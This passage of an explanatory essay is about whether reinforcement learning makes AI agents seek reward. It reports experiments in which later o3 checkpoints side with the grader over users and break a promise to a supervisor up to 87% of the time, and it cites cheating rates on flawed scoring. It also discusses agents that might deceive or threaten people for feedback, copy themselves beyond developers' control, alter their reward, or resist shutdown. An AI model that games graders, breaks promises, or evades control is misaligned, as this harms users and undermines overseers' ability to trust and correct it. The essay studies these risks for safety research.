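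*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking thoughts were at the start, the more varied the training had to be before they took over, and the relationship was close to a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

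This result is compatible with CoinRun, even though more variety fixed the problem there. Variety removes narrow proxies such as "move right", but the goal of getting reward is hard to train away by adding levels, since a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants will get as much reward as an agent with the intended goal.

Reward-seeking still has to appear before training can strengthen it. In the trait simulation, a trait could not become more common if no action displayed it, however well it would have done. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds that what a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries first. The CoinRun agent could not have tried to please a grader because it had no concept of one, but a language model can because it has read a great deal about how developers train language models.

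### What language models do when they learn what the grader wants

It is hard to tell whether a model wants reward, because a model that wants to help users and one that wants a high score usually do the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated program that scores it in training.

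Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, each matching its own grader's preference, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

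The documents had to describe two parties in conflict because, in early trials that described only one, models assumed that other parties would agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

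To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, then used the method to try to identify that party. This mostly worked, except with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

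They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The change therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general change in how the model responds to documents.

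In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
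|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that case could have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy. The late version also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, which suggests that it already acted as if finishing the task was what counted.

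Some of these versions also reasoned openly about their graders. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader would reward an even one. The model noticed the conflict and decided to satisfy the grader.

This is good evidence against a confident version of Turner's view, on which models should rarely come to aim at reward. It doesn't contradict his account of how reward works, because training could have reinforced thoughts about the grader just as it reinforces other thoughts. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know why the model follows the grader. It might care about a high score for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could favour the first motive, since the extra step of reasoning from a high score to a distant goal might never be needed during training and could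 fade.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This might be because the models differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, or in how much they had learned about graders. Either way, the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a reward-seeker.

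More recent commercial models also seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. The low rates are good for users, but they don't reveal the models' goals, because a model that wanted a high score and expected a penalty for cheating would behave just as well. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish such a model from one that wants what was meant, by giving copies of these models opposite beliefs about whether the grader penalises cheating.

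### LeCun's cost module

Two well-known proposals for building more capable agents make the source of motivation explicit. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gives it a separate module. An "intrinsic cost", which engineers write and learning can't change, measures the agent's discomfort, including its equivalents of pain and hunger. A trainable critic predicts future discomfort. The agent uses a learned model of the world to imagine what each plan would lead to, and looks for the plan with the lowest cost. The cost of a situation is

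Σ u × intrinsic cost + Σ v × critic's prediction

where the weights u and v can change with the task.

LeCun's agent could avoid some of the mistakes in CoinRun, because it can apply its fixed rule to situations it has only imagined. If it imagined reaching the wall without a coin, the rule would give that outcome a poor score, and the agent could look for a better plan. The rats that approached the salt lever seem to have done something similar when they worked out what salt would be worth now. But an agent can imagine only so far ahead. Beyond that it has to rely on its critic, which could learn to value the wall, as the critic in CoinRun did.

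Byrnes objects that LeCun does not say which intrinsic costs would make a machine care about people, or how to write them as code. The cost module would also have to recognise a person's suffering in the patterns of a learned world model, which is the grounding problem again. Even if the module were right, the agent's plans would depend partly on a critic that might have learned something else.

LeCun's general answer to such worries is that engineers will find and correct bad objectives as they build these machines, much as they made jet engines safe through years of refinement. He also argues that the wish to dominate others evolved in social animals, so a machine won't have it unless someone builds it in.

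The second point is plausible about an inborn wish for status, but an agent can seek power without engineers giving it a drive to dominate. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may prevent people from shutting it down because it couldn't achieve its goal while switched off.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped develop modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable events in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one that teaches Spanish according to exam results.

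A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's request. The user's satisfaction would in turn train that network. There are thus two levels of learning:

1. The agent learns to improve the measurements that currently count as reward.
2. The reward network learns which measurements lead to satisfied users.

Silver and Sutton see the second level as a safeguard. If an agent started making too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward network could change the agent's reward before the agent used up the world's resources.

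Byrnes thinks this fails in both of the ways described above. The first is specification gaming. If reward depends on human feedback, a sufficiently capable agent could get good feedback by deceiving or threatening people. Training the agent for longer would make this worse, because the agent would fit the reward function's flaws more closely.

The second is goal misgeneralisation. An agent judges a new plan with its learned value function, and the reward function can correct that judgement only after the agent has carried out the plan. For most plans this is soon enough. If an AI fitness coach recommends too much running, the user complains and the coach improves. But if an agent plans to copy itself to computers outside its developers' control, or to change its own reward function, the correction may come too late.

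Silver and Sutton's safeguard therefore seems reasonable for agents whose mistakes are small and easy to notice. It offers much less protection against an agent that can interfere with the feedback, the kind Byrnes worries about.

### Whether more neural detail would help

More detail about the brain's reward function could help with the lying problem. If people avoid secret cruelty partly because their reward function responds to their own thoughts, an engineer would want to know which thoughts it responds to and how it detects them.

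The same detail would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Its designers knew its one-line reward function completely. The agent went wrong because of what was easy for its network to learn and what its training levels contained. An agent trained on an exact copy of a human reward function could go wrong in the same ways.

Detail about how brains learn might be more useful here. Byrnes describes a dilemma about how long to let reward shape an agent's desires. If training stops too early, the agent may keep a crude goal such as "move right". If it continues indefinitely, the agent may learn to exploit every error in the reward function. He has no solution he finds satisfactory, and expects that switching off all learning after a fixed time would be too crude.

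Brains may switch off some kinds of learning at certain times, as Byrnes supposes happens in goslings once they have learned what their mother looks like. Recordings could show which connections stop changing and when, and an engineer might then be able to copy the schedule without copying the neurons. In Shapira's 2026 interview, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes says he has recently moved from working out how social instincts operate in the brain to relating what he has learned to reinforcement learning in machines.

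The experiences that turn a child's inborn drives into adult values are not in the genome, and would not be in a wiring map of a newborn's brain. An adult's brain contains the effects of those experiences, but a researcher who copied those effects would copy one person's values without learning which experiences had produced them. To learn that, researchers would have to compare people who had different childhoods, or train many agents with the same reward function and vary their experiences, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coins.

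*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers may be able to influence a language model's goals by changing what it explores, because the reward function can only evaluate motivations that the model tries out. If a model first learns to solve tasks because it wants to help, and that motive already earns a high reward, the model might keep it even though a reward-seeking motive would have earned just as much.

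The best evidence about an agent's goals may come from its own artificial neurons. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was influencing what the model did.
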